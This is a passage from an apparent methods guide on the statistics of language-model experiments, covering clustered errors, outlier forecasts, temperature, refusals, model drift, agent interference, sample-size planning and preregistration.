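The chi-square test also assumes that the 2,184 observations are independent, but the changes cluster by text. The appendix gives standard errors calculated from the 14 texts, which are 1.9 to 2.9 times as large as they would be if the answers were independent. At the larger ratio, the variance is about eight times as large. Dividing the chi-square statistic of 117.8 by eight gives about 15, which raises the *p*-value to roughly 0.002. The four models probably did differ, but the evidence is much weaker than the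 uncorrected *p*-value of 10⁻²⁵ suggests.

### A few wild answers

One implausible answer can dominate an average. Zarifhonarvar reports that DeepSeek-V3's one-year inflation forecasts had a standard deviation of 37.33 points, compared with 0.30 to 0.58 for the other six models. In the same data, information about current inflation and all available projections seemed to raise DeepSeek's forecast by 4.22 points, while nearly the same information, with projections for one year only, seemed to lower it by 0.68.

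A single answer could explain both oddities. The 7,580 personas were split into ten groups of about 758. One forecast of 3,250% would raise its group's average by about 4.3 points and give the whole set a standard deviation of about 37. Several smaller errors could do the same. In either case, the group's median would hardly have moved, and the 4.22 is not evidence about how DeepSeek responds to projections.

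A high temperature setting, which makes a model's word choice more random, can produce many such answers. When Zarifhonarvar raised GPT-4o's temperature to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, its inflation forecasts averaged 121.57%, with a standard deviation of 4,819.63. Lower temperatures gave nearly the same results as the default.

Setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness changes what the experiment measures. The model then always gives its most probable answer, so even a large change in the probabilities may not show, as with majority answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend the developer's default temperature, and a fixed random seed so that others can reproduce the results. A single seed would repeat the same random draws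 in every run, so it is better to use a list of different seeds and publish it with the data.

### Missing answers

Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that only four reported how many answers were invalid. Researchers usually discard refusals and keep asking until they have enough valid answers. The final sample then looks complete, even if the treatment text doubled the number of refusals.

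In their debates and persuasion tests, Geng and colleagues asked each model 60 questions three times, which should give 180 answers. But GPT-5's figures of 54.7% and 72.7% aren't possible shares of 180. For example, 98 answers would be 54.4% and 99 would be 55.0%. The figures for the two open models all fit. Some of GPT-5's answers are therefore probably missing from the calculation, though perhaps only a few, since 98 out of 179 would give 54.7%.

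A researcher can show how much missing answers could matter by counting them all as support, then all as opposition. In the earlier example, 60 treated runs were in favour of the performance, 20 were against and 20 were refusals, so support would have been between 60% and 80% if the model had always chosen. When that range is too wide to be useful, the refusals are a main result.

### Models that change during the experiment

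Developers can update a commercial model without changing its name. If a researcher runs the control condition on Monday and the treatment on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the treatment text. Wang and colleagues used dated versions such as GPT-4o-2024-11-20, which reduces the risk, though a developer may still change the surrounding software. Mixing control and treatment prompts in random order protects the comparison, because any update then affects both conditions. Repeating some control prompts at the end will show whether the model's answers have drifted.

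### Agents that influence one another

So far, each run has been a separate conversation. When agents talk to one another, an agent's answer depends on both its own context and what the others have read. Statisticians call this interference. Suppose half the agents in a group read an essay against the street performance and then discuss it with the other half, who serve as controls. The essay's arguments then reach the controls too, so the difference between the two halves will probably understate the essay's effect.

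*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found signs of this in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. The experimenters instructed one or two agents to persuade the rest, and measured the other agents' beliefs after each of ten rounds. With two rival persuaders, agents' beliefs also moved when another agent, which had no instructions to persuade, passed on the second persuader's position. This happened with all four models. The movement was at most about half a percentage point per exposure, and the paper describes it as an association because the experimenters didn't assign exposures at random.

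Interference also reduces the number of independent observations. A network of 40 agents produces nearly 400 measurements in ten rounds, but all of them come from one shared discussion. The paper's main regressions treat each agent in each round as an observation. Their standard errors allow for unequal variances but not for this dependence. Clustering the standard errors by network run would be safer.

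The paper also concludes that dense networks weaken a lone persuader and strengthen the first of two rivals. However, only one of its five networks was dense, so some other feature of that network could explain the pattern. Finding the pattern in all four models doesn't rule this out, because they all used the same dense network.

The straightforward solution is to assign whole networks to conditions and count each network once. The same applies to a debate between two models. If one concedes, the other has less reason to, so their final answers are closer to one observation than two.

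### How many questions are enough

Wang and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 24 simulations per condition for decisions about risk, and 18 for decisions about sharing money, to detect a difference of 0.01 on their measure of economic rationality, which runs from 0 to 1. They used 100. This calculation covers variation between runs of one set of tasks, and more runs can't show whether a different set would give the same result.

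To include the questions, the researcher can start from the variance formula. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect δ at the 5% level, the standard error has to be about δ/2.8, which requires

*K* = (2.8/δ)² · [σ² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

questions. For an effect of 10 percentage points, with σ at 0.30 and answers near 50/50, this gives:

| Runs per condition | Questions needed | Total answers |
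|---|---|---|
| 1 | 463 | 926 |
| 3 | 202 | 1,212 |
| 10 | 110 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 75 | 15,000 |

One run per question needs the fewest answers but requires writing 463 good questions. Ten runs per question is a reasonable compromise when questions are hard to write and runs are easy to add. An experiment with 30 questions could reliably detect only effects of about 16 points or more, even with 100 runs per question.

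σ has to be estimated from a pilot. Noise between runs accounts for some of the variation in the pilot's measured effects, so the researcher should subtract the variance it adds. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.37 with ten runs per condition, and noise adds a variance of 0.05, then σ is about √(0.37² − 0.05), or 0.29. A pilot with few questions gives only a rough estimate, so it is wise to plan for a somewhat larger σ.

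### What to fix before seeing the data

Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, is less of a safeguard with models than with people. A researcher can run the whole experiment overnight for a few dollars, see what works, and register it the next morning. The plan should therefore disclose every earlier run, and the main test should use questions that the model did not face in the pilot. The plan should also state:

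- the estimand, including which questions, texts and models the conclusion will cover
- the exact prompts, and the rule for choosing the questions and texts
- the comparison condition, and the effect size that will count as the main result
- the dated model version, the temperature, the system prompt and the order of the runs
- the number of questions and runs, and when to stop collecting answers
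- what to do with refusals, unreadable answers and numbers outside a stated range
- the unit of analysis and the formula for the standard error
- which differences between models or wordings to test, and how to correct for testing several
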